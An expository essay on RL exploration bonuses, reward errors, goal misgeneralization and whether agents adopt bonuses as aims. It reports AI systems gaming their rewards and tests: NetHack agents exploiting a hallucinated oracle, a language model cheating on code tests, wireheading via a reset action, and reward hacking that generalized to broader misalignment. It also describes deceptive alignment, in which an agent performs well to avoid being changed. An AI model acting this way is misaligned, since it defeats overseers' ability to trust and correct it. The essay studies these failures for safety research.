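Comparing task returns would miss some failures of exploration rewards. Burda and colleagues noticed that agents trained with RND often settled into a strange routine after collecting all the points they could reliably get. In Montezuma's Revenge, they jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Agents in Pitfall! behaved similarly. The researchers suggest that the bonus stays high in dangerous situations because these are hard to reach, so agents have seen few of them.

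The reward's design may have contributed. Burda and colleagues plotted the bonus over one episode and found that it spiked when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. They also had the agent keep counting future bonuses after a game ended, because otherwise it might have become too cautious to explore.

These agents resemble the parcel robot at night. No more points were within easy reach, so the exploration bonus determined what they did. The evidence is weak because the researchers watched the agents but didn't count how often this happened. Also, in a video game, the only harm hazards can do is lose the agent points. Still, the average score of 8,152 doesn't reflect this behavior, so a designer who looked only at scores would have approved an agent that plays with hazards when it can't easily earn more points.

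An exploration reward can also help an agent exploit a mistake in the task reward. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play NetHack, a game set in a multi-level dungeon. They showed the language model Llama 2 pairs of messages from the game and had it choose the more promising one. They used these choices to train a reward function that rewards messages such as "The door opens", but gives less reward each time a message recurs within an episode. Agents trained on this reward alone scored higher in the game than agents trained on the score itself.

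One task was to find the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. Agents trained on both rewards succeeded about 30 percent of the time, whereas earlier methods had made no real progress without human demonstrations. But the agents trained on both rewards almost never went past the first level. They survived for thousands of turns until they met a yellow mould, killed it and ate it, which made them hallucinate. They then stayed near another monster without attacking it until it happened to look like the oracle, and the game recorded a success.

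Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition. The error was in the task reward, which counted a hallucinated oracle as a real one. Agents trained only on the task reward never found out how to exploit this, and agents trained only on the language model's reward played sensibly. Adding the language model's reward to the task reward gave agents the survival skills they needed to exploit the error. When the researchers reworded the language model's instructions without much changing their meaning, the resulting agents went down the dungeon to look for the oracle as intended.

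A novelty bonus sends agents to places where nobody has checked the task reward. The robot in Lavaland instead avoided unfamiliar ground because its reward might be wrong there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that such a robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. An agent with a novelty bonus is more likely to find unexpected benefits like this, but also to reach places where its task reward is wrong.

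Free choice of bonuses makes errors more likely when designers choose by task return, because trying more bonuses searches more thoroughly for flaws in the task reward. Suppose one bonus in a hundred leads agents to a trick that scores higher than playing as intended. A designer who tries one bonus has a 1 percent chance of ending up with the trick, while one who tries a hundred independently chosen bonuses and keeps the highest-scoring has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

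The remedy is to have people watch what the agent does, as OpenAI proposed for the boat. In NetHack this would have taken very little effort, because the agent was supposed to descend more than five levels but hardly ever left the first.

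## Does a changing reward erase its own errors?

People can catch a bad bonus by watching the agent, but if the bonus fades during training, the error it causes might disappear without anyone noticing it. Once the bonus is small enough, only the task reward affects which behaviour scores best. For some bonuses, this does remove the error.

### How long a fading bonus distorts behaviour

Suppose the television from the earlier example shows one still picture. Looking at it gives a bonus of 0.2/√N, where N is the number of looks so far. The goal remains ten steps away and worth 0.904. With a discount factor of 0.99, watching forever would be worth 100 × 0.2/√N = 20/√N if the bonus stayed at its current size.

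| Looks so far | Bonus per look | Value of watching forever at that bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 490 | 0.009 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.2 |

After about 490 looks, walking to the goal becomes the better choice. An agent that foresaw the decline in the bonus would leave at the same point. Each extra look delays the goal by one step, which reduces its value by 1 percent of 0.904, or about 0.009. The bonus falls below that at about the 490th look.

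The error therefore delays the agent by 490 steps. A constant bonus of 0.02, a tenth of this one's starting size, would keep the agent at the screen forever. But the delay grows with the square of the starting bonus, so doubling the bonus to 0.4 would raise the delay to almost 2,000 steps. The delay also applies to each picture separately, so a building with a thousand different pictures could delay the agent by 490,000 steps.

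Caron and colleagues prove a similar result for information gain. As the agent becomes certain of how its environment works, the bonus shrinks to zero, and the value of any policy under the combined reward approaches its value under the task reward. The proof assumes that the agent's initial beliefs don't rule out the truth, and it describes only what happens with unlimited data.

The bonus can decline very slowly. For one type of model, the derived rate is n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where n is the amount of data, d is the number of dimensions in the agent's states and actions, and α measures how smoothly the environment responds. If d equals α, halving the bonus takes eight times as much data. If d is eight times α, it takes about a thousand times as much. Halving a count bonus takes only four times as many visits.

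### Bonuses that stay high

Prediction error on a noisy television doesn't fade in this way. Empowerment rewards can also last indefinitely. In the alarm machine example, Viteri and colleagues calculate that an agent playing with the display earns an average of half a bit per step for as long as it runs. Novelty rewards measured against a frozen model can persist too, because the model is never updated to predict what the agent does.

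Even a count bonus stays high if the agent never runs out of new states. If every room leads to another new room, every visit is a first visit and gives a bonus of 0.2, so exploring forever is worth 20. A ten-by-ten screen of black and white dots can show 2¹⁰⁰ different pictures, so an agent that counted exact pictures would almost never see a repeat.

An entropy bonus with a fixed weight doesn't fade either. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers that give rewards of 1 and 0.9, and its entropy bonus has a weight of 0.1. The policy that maximizes reward plus bonus chooses each lever with probability proportional to exp(reward/0.1), so even a fully trained agent pulls the worse lever 27 percent of the time.

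*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that entropy has an upper limit, so the policy that is best with the bonus is still approximately optimal for the task. The approximation can be poor, however. With four actions, a weight of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted bonus can total up to 0.01 × ln 4 / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 1.39. That is more than the 0.904 for reaching the goal, so the limit alone doesn't ensure that the agent goes there.

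In the lever example, the agent is still more likely to choose the better lever. But when an agent makes a series of choices, the bonus can favour a worse route because that route leaves more options open later. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that entropy bonuses can cause training to produce worse policies in complex control problems.

Designers can remove this error by reducing the weight on the entropy bonus during training. In *Entropy annealing for policy mirror descent in continuous time and space*, Sethi, Šiška and Zhang (2024) prove that, for a class of continuous-time control problems, learning with a fixed weight converges exponentially fast to the best policy for the altered reward. If the weight declines at a suitable rate, learning converges to the best policy for the task, but more slowly. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient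 Methods* (2020) analyses the simpler remedy, for a one-state problem, of training with the bonus for a while and then switching it off.

### Choosing when the bonus should end

Lowering the weight during training also works for other bonuses. *An Evaluation Study of Intrinsic Motivation Techniques applied to Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a schedule that cuts the weight to a hundredth of its starting value by the end of training. This would reduce even a noisy television's constant bonus from 0.2 to 0.002, below the 0.009 at which the agent prefers the goal.

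The result is sensitive to how fast the bonus decays, though. *Go Beyond Imagination* (2023) tested several decay rates on a map with 12 rooms. At the fastest rate, the bonus sometimes became very small before the agent had found any goal, and the agent learned little. At half that rate, the bonus stayed large late in training and distracted the agent from the task.

Some designers keep a bonus from fading. *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (2021) reports that, in training without a task reward, ordinary bonuses shrank so much that agents stopped learning from them. Its method resets the visit counts, and the exploration reward rose as the agent learned to interact with more objects. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) uses a reset for agents that combine vision and language. These agents learned reasonably well without the reset but better with it, particularly late in training. Designers'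 interest in faster learning can therefore conflict with the safety benefit of letting the bonus disappear.

A bonus may also still be present when training ends. Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Retraining for Online RL*, measured the RND bonus on two simulated tasks, one with a robotic hand and one with a four-legged robot in a maze. The bonus didn't reach zero on either task, and in the maze it rose during training. It might have faded with more training, but it may still influence the policy that exists when training stops.

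### Old bonuses in value estimates

Removing the bonus may not immediately change what the agent does. Many algorithms store estimates of the total reward that will follow each action. If the agent trains on the combined reward, these estimates include expected bonuses, and they change only through further learning.

Suppose an agent values watching television at 2 when the designer removes the bonus. With a learning rate of 0.1, a standard algorithm moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. The reward is now 0, but the next step is more watching, which the agent still values at 2. The new estimate is

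2 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.99 × 2 − 2) = 1.998

Each look lowers the estimate by only a thousandth, so the estimate needs about 790 more looks to fall below the goal's 0.904. If learning stops when the bonus stops, the agent keeps watching forever.

Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, tested what happens when exploration stops. In one small grid world, a taxi had to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. Some agents learned from a combined reward. Others kept separate estimates for the task and for exploration, and chose actions using a weighted sum of the two. The researchers could switch off exploration in these agents by setting the exploration weight to zero.

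Exploration stopped once an agent had scored above 0.1 in five test episodes in a row. Both methods reached this target in nine of ten runs, but agents trained on the combined reward needed 242 episodes on average, while agents with separate estimates needed 111. After exploration stopped, agents trained on the combined reward averaged −33.26, and agents with separate estimates averaged 0.08.

This is direct evidence that removing a bonus can leave harmful behaviour behind, but the test was severe. The exploration reward was a penalty of 1 for every repeated action in the same state, so it didn't fade with experience. The researchers also turned off the agents' learning along with exploration, so the agents couldn't correct their estimates. In a different grid world, they switched exploration back on after ten episodes, and both kinds of agent then improved at a similar rate, which suggests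 that the damage wasn't permanent.

Stored experience can also prolong the effect of an old bonus. Many algorithms train repeatedly on a buffer of past steps, and if the buffer records each bonus at its original size, the agent keeps learning from rewards that no longer apply. Morere and Ramos avoid this in their algorithm by recalculating the stored exploration rewards after every episode. The relationship between the speed of reward change and the stability of learning is unresolved, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

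### Pretraining on exploration rewards

Some researchers train agents on an exploration reward first and introduce the task later, which lets them test whether the first stage interferes with the second. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) tested this in *URLB* with eight exploration methods on a simulated walker, a four-legged robot and a robotic arm. Agents trained for up to two million steps without a task reward, then for 100,000 steps on one of 12 tasks. The researchers emptied the replay buffer between the stages but kept the networks' weights.

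The best methods reached 40 to 70 percent of the score of an agent trained on the task alone for two million steps. In 9 of 18 comparisons, longer pretraining either didn't improve the later score or made it worse. When agents received exact positions instead of images, starting from random weights worked about as well as most forms of pretraining. Pretraining was more useful with images, probably because the agents also had to learn to interpret them.

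Old value estimates might explain some of the poor results. *Behavior From the Void* (2021) suggests that one pretraining method did badly on some games because its exploration rewards and the later task rewards were on different scales. It proposes resetting the parts of the network that choose actions and estimate their value, while keeping the rest. But Laskin and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

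Later work shows that longer pretraining isn't always harmful. In *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022), a different method generally kept improving with up to four million steps of pretraining on the same benchmark. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compared exploration rewards for agents that learn a model of their environment. Rewarding curiosity while training the model to reconstruct what the agent observed worked best overall.

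A theoretical result also gives reason for optimism. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes a proof by Jin and others that, for tasks of limited length, an agent can collect enough data without any task reward to calculate a near-optimal policy for whatever reward comes later. An exploration reward can therefore be entirely unrelated to the eventual task and still produce the data needed for it.

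However, these studies judge pretraining mainly by later task scores. A robot that learned to sort parcels perfectly but still opened them at night would get the highest possible score. The scores can show that exploration hurt the later task, but not that the agent has stopped exploring in cases where exploring doesn't affect the task reward.

### Training a new policy without the bonus

A designer who doesn't trust the exploration reward to fade can use the exploring agent only to collect data and train a separate policy on the task reward alone. *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (2021) train this task policy alongside the exploring one. Mark and colleagues train it from scratch afterwards, on all the data.

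A small map illustrates the method. A wall blocks the direct way to a goal, and the agent starts with recordings of a long route over the wall, but a shorter route runs under it. A large count bonus makes the agent search widely enough to find the shorter route. But the bonus is so large that the best policy under the combined reward doesn't seek the goal at all. A new policy trained on the same data without the bonus takes the shorter route.

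The method also worked on harder tasks. On six simulated manipulation tasks, it raised one algorithm's average score from 66.7 to 84.3. On two locomotion tasks with rare rewards, agents trained on the combined reward succeeded in 27.5 percent of attempts, while the retrained policies succeeded in 73 percent. In some runs, the retrained policy did well even though the exploring policy failed to reach the goal.

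Retraining might have helped simply because a new network is free of the harmful effects of early training. *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Igl, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) reports that such effects can last. In its experiments, image classifiers trained for 2,500 passes through the data. The first 1,000 passes used wrong labels, changing labels or only part of the data, and the last 1,500 used the full, correct data. The classifiers ended with almost normal accuracy on the training images but did significantly worse than normal on new ones. In reinforcement learning, periodically training a new network to copy the current agent improved performance on new levels of several games.

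Mark and colleagues checked this explanation by training a new network on the same data while keeping the bonus fixed at its latest values. The new network did much worse than the one trained without a bonus, so on the tasks they tested, the remaining bonus was a larger problem than the old network's earlier training. The effect Igl and colleagues found isn't specific to exploration rewards, because an agent's data and value estimates change during training even when its reward doesn't.

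Retraining removes the exploration reward more reliably than waiting for it to fade, since the new policy never receives it. It takes extra computation, and the learning algorithm has to use conservative value estimates for actions that the data doesn't cover. When Mark and colleagues used an ordinary algorithm, its value estimates grew out of control and it learned nothing useful. Retraining also can't repair a mistake in the task reward.

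### Making a moving reward fixed

A changing reward can also be hard to learn from, because the agent can't see why it changes. People inspecting the reward have a similar problem. The formula 0.2/√N gives 0.2 on the first visit and 0.009 on the 490th, so the code alone doesn't show what reward the agent was getting at a given time. They would also need the visit counts or, for RND, the predicting network's weights from that time.

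Creus Castanyer and colleagues propose adding the table of visit counts to the agent's observations, which makes the reward fixed and addresses both problems. Anyone with a record of those observations can then work out the bonus at every step.

In one maze, the agent had to perform 75 coordinated actions in sequence to reach a goal. Without a bonus, it never received the task reward. Three of the four algorithms tested came close to the best possible score, but only when the agent could see the counts. One of the three had a memory and could in principle have tracked the counts itself, yet it still benefited from seeing them. In larger environments, the researchers replaced the counts with a compact summary of where the agent had been. This helped agents cover more ground in 100 simulated apartments they hadn't seen in training.

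They also compared their method with one that trains separate policies for exploration and the task. The test was DeepSea, a grid in which the agent moves down one row at a time and reaches the goal only if it goes right at every step. Each table cell gives two average scores, the first with separate policies and the second with visible counts. Reaching the goal is worth almost 1.

| Learning algorithm | 10 rows | 14 rows | 20 rows | 24 rows | 30 rows |
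|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.98 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.78 | 0.40 → 0.70 | 0.53 → 0.65 | 0.10 → 0.42 |
| A2C | 0.98 → 0.94 | 0.65 → 0.45 | 0.42 → 0.11 | 0.07 → 0.08 | 0.09 → 0.04 |
| PPO | 0.61 → 0.77 | 0.92 → 0.67 | −0.01 → 0.13 | 0.63 → 0.07 | −0.01 → 0.09 |

Visible counts clearly helped DQN on the three largest grids. With A2C they usually did worse than separate policies, and with PPO the results were mixed. The scores also varied widely between evaluation episodes, so the method isn't a general replacement for separate policies.

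A reward that never changes can still be the wrong reward. If a noisy television keeps producing new pictures, each with a count of zero, an agent that sees the counts can learn to seek out those pictures more efficiently. The counts can steer an agent directly. Creus Castanyer and colleagues took agents trained only to explore and gave them a false table of counts that marked every square but one as visited. The agents headed for the remaining square.

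Designers could use this to stop the agent from exploring, by marking everything as visited. But it also means that the policy still contains the exploring behaviour after the bonus has faded. An agent that receives a fresh table in a new building may start exploring again, even without further training.

### When change is a risk

A bonus can also return if training continues somewhere new. In a familiar building where every count is high, a designer sees how the agent behaves with almost no bonus. In a new building the counts start at zero, and each new picture is again worth 490 looks. A test in the first building wouldn't reveal this, whereas a constant bonus would have affected the agent's behaviour there too. A changing reward can therefore make a test unrepresentative. Designers can reduce this risk by removing the bonus from any further training and testing the agent in unfamiliar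 places.

Otherwise, the main danger is that the bonus fades too late or not at all. Theorem 4.3 limits the eventual influence of certain bonuses, but neither it nor the decay results set a deadline that a developer can rely on. Byrnes's concern that developers may turn off curiosity too late also applies here. Wasting 490 steps in a simulator does very little harm, but an agent that can do serious damage might do it on the first wasted step.

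## Does the trained agent take up the exploration reward as its own aim?

When a bonus fades or a designer removes it, the policy it helped train remains. The fourth premise of the pessimistic argument is that this policy may keep pursuing what the bonus rewarded, as an end in itself. Leftover habits alone don't establish this, because an agent can habitually open doors without having any aim concerning what is behind them.

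### Errors in the reward and errors in the agent

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, supplied the terms in which researchers usually discuss this worry. They distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. People designed the bottle cap to keep water in a bottle, but the cap doesn't search for ways to keep water in. A neural network might do something closer to searching. If training produces a network that compares possible plans by an internal standard and carries out the best one, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer and the standard its mesa-objective. Their name for the training objective is the base objective. They summarise the relation between the two as

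θ* = arg max_θ 𝔼[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = arg max_π 𝔼[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and π_θ is the policy the network computes from its own objective, O_mesa. Training searches for the weights whose policy scores best on O_base. O_mesa affects that score only through the policy, so two networks with different objectives score the same if they behave alike in training. Once training ends, the network's actions no longer depend on O_base.

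Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching doors, and every door in its training mazes is red. An agent that aims for doors and one that aims for red things will behave the same way in those mazes. In a building with blue doors and red furniture, the first will go to the doors and the second to the furniture.

Hubinger and colleagues define the outer alignment problem as the gap between the base objective and what the programmers want, and the inner alignment problem as the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. A bonus that makes watching television the best policy is an outer alignment failure, which a designer can find by analysing the reward without training anything. If the agent keeps looking for televisions after training, its aim matches the reward it trained on, so inner alignment has in a sense succeeded.

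The classification changes if the bonus has faded to zero by the end of training, because the training objective is then the task reward alone. If the agent still seeks out televisions, what it learned differs from that objective.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. Designers of exploration rewards do this on purpose. But an agent can also come to pursue a means for its own sake when the reward function includes only the end.

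### Wrong aims from sound rewards

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in several video games. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

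In another game, agents earned a reward only for opening chests, not for collecting keys, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, but agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys it already held, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

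Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from misspecification, in which an agent behaves badly while scoring well on the reward it was given. The key collectors scored poorly on the reward they were trained on. By this test, an agent that watches television for a permanent bonus has a misspecified reward. An agent that keeps seeking out televisions in a building where they give no bonus may show goal misgeneralization, provided it does so competently.

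The researchers also propose a way to distinguish a wrong aim from incompetence. They compare how probable an agent's path is if the agent is pursuing some goal with how probable it is if the agent is following a fixed rule that serves no goal. They tested this on two kinds of failure in a small grid. When they moved the target and the agent still reliably went to the target's old position, the method gave a probability above 99.9 percent that the agent was goal-directed. When they moved the starting point and an agent that had memorised one route got lost, the probability was about 7 percent. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

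These results support part of the pessimistic argument. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute aim when it is simpler than the intended one or is rewarded more often, and exploration rewards are frequent by design. Hubinger and colleagues add that pursuing a substitute can take less computation. A child who cared only about having descendants would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of having any, and it is easier to avoid pain directly. Similarly, an agent that values exploring doesn't have to work out each time whether exploring will help.

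But the same reasoning applies to agents that never receive an exploration reward. If exploring reliably leads to task reward, an agent may learn to value exploring, just as the agents in the chest game learned to collect keys. Removing every exploration reward would therefore not eliminate the risk.

More varied training can reduce this problem. In CoinRun, agents did much better when the coin was placed randomly in just 2 percent of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues repeated the original result and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level could then find coins anywhere in the level. An exploration bonus might help by leading agents into more varied situations, but only if the environment contains them. In the original CoinRun levels, every coin was at the right-hand end, so even an agent that explored each level fully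 would never have found one elsewhere.

Inferring an agent's aim from its score is harder than these examples suggest. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin only 3.63 percentage points more often than a baseline agent, which got it 55.5 percent of the time. The standard agent might have scored higher because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. With a different method, an agent that kept learning on the test levels without reward information did learn to go for the coin.

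An agent's estimates of future reward can also mislead researchers about its aim. In the CoinRun agents, one part of the network chose actions and another estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had usually been, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. An old exploration bonus could likewise still affect a network's estimates without controlling what the agent does.

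### When a disposition outlasts its reward

Suppose a designer removes the television bonus and goes on training. The agent walks to the goal with probability p and otherwise watches the screen, and walking brings Δ more task return than watching. Under a simple policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely the better they turn out, the log-odds of walking, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise on average at a rate proportional to

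p(1 − p)Δ

An agent that still walks to the goal one time in ten will unlearn the habit it formed under the bonus fairly quickly. If it walks there one time in a thousand, it takes about 76 times as long to reach the point where it goes there half the time, because it rarely tries the better option. Whether the habit persists therefore depends on how firmly the bonus fixed it, as well as on how long ago the bonus ended.

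The parcel robot is a worse case. At night, opening parcels and standing still earn the same task reward, so Δ is 0 and the expected change is 0. Further training on the task therefore does not discourage opening parcels. Retraining corrects a disposition only where it lowers task reward, which is also where a designer is most likely to notice it. Training a new policy without the bonus avoids the problem if the new policy doesn't copy the old one's behaviour.

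Hubinger and colleagues describe deceptive alignment as a further possibility for much more capable systems. An agent that understood its training and had a different aim might do the task well to avoid being changed. An agent with a lasting aim of seeking novelty could then keep that aim through retraining. This would make Byrnes's worry about removing curiosity too late much more serious, but the agents in these experiments are far from capable of such deception.

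The clearest sign of a lasting disposition to explore comes from the agents that Creus Castanyer and colleagues misled with a false table of visit counts. The agents headed for the square marked as unvisited, so they were responding to novelty and not to a familiar place. However, those agents could see the counts. An agent with neither counts nor a memory can't tell whether it has been in a room before, so a count bonus can teach it only cruder habits, such as following corridors.

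### Reward as a cause of behaviour and reward as a goal

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues against assuming that agents come to want whatever their training maximises. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at that moment, so the reward strengthens the computations that got the rubbish into the bin, without automatically giving the robot an interest in the button.

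Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with reward. If the goal is the only red object in the room, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but people don't generally try to maximise the number of their descendants.

Turner's main target is the "reward optimizer", an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. An agent that values novelty is not a reward optimizer in this sense. On Turner's account, rewarding a robot for picking up rubbish builds in a tendency to seek rubbish, so rewarding an agent for finding new places could build in a tendency to seek new places. The argument therefore gives little reason to reject the fourth premise. It does rule out inferring an agent's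 aim directly from the formula for its bonus. A bonus of 1/√N(s) might produce an agent that seeks rarely visited states, one that opens doors, or one that keeps moving.

The essay's argument also depends on agents not exploring everything. Some learning algorithms provably find the best policy if they try everything often enough, so they would eventually lead an agent to any sufficiently rewarding drug. Turner points out that real agents won't try everything, since an AI that tried every action would soon destroy itself. But an exploration reward encourages agents to try new things, which makes them more likely to stumble on their own reward button early, when pressing it could become a habit. For that case, Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand what pressing it would do.

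Critics have questioned how widely the argument applies. Turner later limited it to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about the essay, reports that the writer Gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay favourably, thinks various kinds of reward-seeking are very likely, though not guaranteed, and cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that cheated on tests of code it wrote. The example is ambiguous because a model can aim to pass a test without aiming at the reward for passing.

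A stronger reply is that an agent that understands its training well could earn more reward by working out what gets rewarded than by simply doing the task. Whenever doing the task and following the reward called for different actions, training would favour the agent that followed the reward. This applies especially to exploration rewards, because they constantly favour actions that the task does not call for. A changing bonus could increase the pressure, since fixed habits would stop earning reward while an agent that tracked the current reward would continue to earn it. This is speculative, and it assumes an agent able to work out how its bonus changes.

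### A two-armed bandit

In one experiment, Lidayan and colleagues separated the system that received an extra reward from the agent that acted. They used meta-learning, in which an outer training process adjusted the agent's network over many simulated two-armed slot machines. One arm paid out with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the agent didn't know which was which. It had ten pulls per machine, and at each step it saw which arm it had last pulled, whether that arm had paid out, and how many pulls remained.

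Only the outer process received the extra reward, which was the number of times the agent had so far pulled the first arm to pay out. Lidayan and colleagues chose this reward because untrained agents switched arms too much. With it, the outer process produced agents that stuck with the first winning arm too often and never performed optimally.

Each further pull of the first arm that paid raises the count by 1, which raises the extra reward at that step and every later step. Switching to the better arm raises the expected payout by at most 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per pull. An agent therefore gets the highest combined reward by never leaving the first arm that paid, whatever happens next. If the worse arm pays on the first pull, staying with it for the other nine gives up an expected 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 payouts.

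Lidayan and colleagues also used the same count as a potential, the form that, by their theorem, does not change which learning strategy is best. These agents learned to concentrate on a winning arm faster than agents without extra reward, and still reached the optimal strategy. The researchers ran each version ten times.

This is the closest direct test of whether an extra reward can become part of a trained agent. The error had become part of the agent's strategy, and because the agent never observed the extra reward, switching that reward off after training would not change how the network played.

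The experiment still doesn't establish the fourth premise. It rewarded agents for repeating an action, which is nearly the opposite of exploring. By similar arithmetic, a bonus of 1 for every switch would make constant switching the best strategy, but the bandit experiment didn't include one. The agents' outer training also still included the extra reward, so the results don't show how quickly further training without it would have corrected the strategy. And an agent that stays with a winning arm for ten pulls may be following a fixed rule rather than pursuing an aim.

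### A capped reward and a reset button

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) studied a hand-designed reward similar to those in the search study, with three needs: to see new views, pick things up, and open doors. The agent again earned reward by reducing the sum of the squared needs, which started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. It lost reward when the needs grew, so satisfying them again only regained what it had lost. No agent could earn more than 0.75 from this reward over an episode.

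Metoyer then added an action that reset all three needs to zero. On DoorKey, 2 of 80 agents learned to solve the task with this action available, compared with 71 of 80 without it. On a second task, KeyCorridor, 0 of 20 agents learned to solve the task with the action and 20 of 20 did without it.

Agents would have earned more reward by solving the task. An agent that failed could earn at most 0.75 in total. After the experiments, Metoyer checked 200 DoorKey layouts and found, for each one, a route that used the reset once or twice, solved the task and earned at least 1.46. The agents averaged about 0.7. The best policy under the combined reward would still have solved the task, so the cap on the bonus worked as a designer would want, but the learning algorithm did not find that policy.

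This behaviour is weak evidence that the agents acquired an aim of keeping their needs low, because their policies stayed close to random. Metoyer calls it wireheading, which means that an agent tampers with its own reward. But the policies' entropy was between 1.84 and 1.94, compared with a maximum of 1.95 for seven equally likely actions. Agents used the reset on between 6 and 27 percent of steps, depending on how fast the needs grew and on a setting of the learning algorithm, while an agent acting at random would use it on 14 percent. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only about one episode in six.

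Most of the agents had reached the goal by chance. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had begun to learn the task before losing it. This looks more like a failure to learn than the adoption of a new goal. Metoyer's untested explanation is that random behaviour already presses the reset about 91 times in a full episode, which keeps the needs low and earns most of the available reward. The frequent small rewards from pressing may then prevent the agent from learning from the rare reward for reaching the goal.

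Charging agents for each reset restored the task:

| Cost per reset | Agents that solved DoorKey | Typical share of steps spent on the reset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

In a simplified version of the task, the best policy stops using the reset once the penalty for using it exceeds about 0.011. Metoyer wrongly predicted that agents would keep using it at a penalty of 0.1. Behavior that disappears under such a small penalty is poor evidence of a deep-seated aim, although the agents trained with the penalty from the start and never had to give up an established habit.

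Only one of the three needs concerns exploration, and resetting relieved all three at once, so the experiment can't show that the exploration need caused the collapse. When Metoyer rewarded agents only for new views, with no reset, at most 11 of 20 solved DoorKey, compared with 17 of 20 given an ordinary novelty bonus.

Another result in the same study looks more like a lasting disposition. When no reset was available and needs grew quickly, nine of ten agents on DoorKey ended up repeatedly picking up and dropping the key, which relieved one need while the other two stayed near their maximum. In a sample of replays, this made up about half or more of their actions. The nine agents' total return averaged −0.94, although every layout had a solution worth at least 0.96.

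These agents had a persistent habit that the reward had helped to create, but they weren't maximising the reward, which fits Turner's account well. In KeyCorridor, the same habit of picking things up rather than exploring appeared early and then faded. At the fastest growth rate, typical agents peaked at about 28 pick-ups per episode, but by the end of training typical agents at every rate made fewer than two. So whether such a habit lasts can depend on the task, even when the reward stays the same.

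### Reward hacking and the motives behind it

Evidence from language models suggests that a flawed reward can affect more than the behavior it directly rewards. The AI company Anthropic found in 2025 that models that learned to exploit the scoring in their training environments also became misaligned across a range of other evaluations. Riché, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, interpret this as the model moving from exploiting one scoring function to adopting a whole misaligned character.

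The effect depended partly on how training presented the exploit. Anthropic's researchers used inoculation prompts, which tell the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable in that setting. According to Riché and colleagues, these prompts changed how the model generalised even when its behaviour in training stayed the same. This is consistent with Hubinger and colleagues' formula, since different aims can produce identical behaviour in training.

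Riché and colleagues say that a model in training explores both what to do and why to do it. A model that finds a flaw in a test might think that it is trying to help in a confusing environment, or that it has found an exploit. If both motives lead to the same answer, they get the same reward, but they may lead to different behaviour later. The researchers therefore propose that developers try to influence which motives a model explores without blocking any high-scoring action. Their suggested methods include using prompts, discarding unwanted training examples, adjusting the model's internal activity, and giving it a way to report tasks whose scoring it could exploit.

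Riché and colleagues use "motivations" to mean internal features that help produce behaviour across many situations, not feelings. They acknowledge that no existing experiment cleanly separates the effect of exploring different motives from that of exploring different actions. A model might also learn to give itself innocent explanations while something else drives its behaviour.

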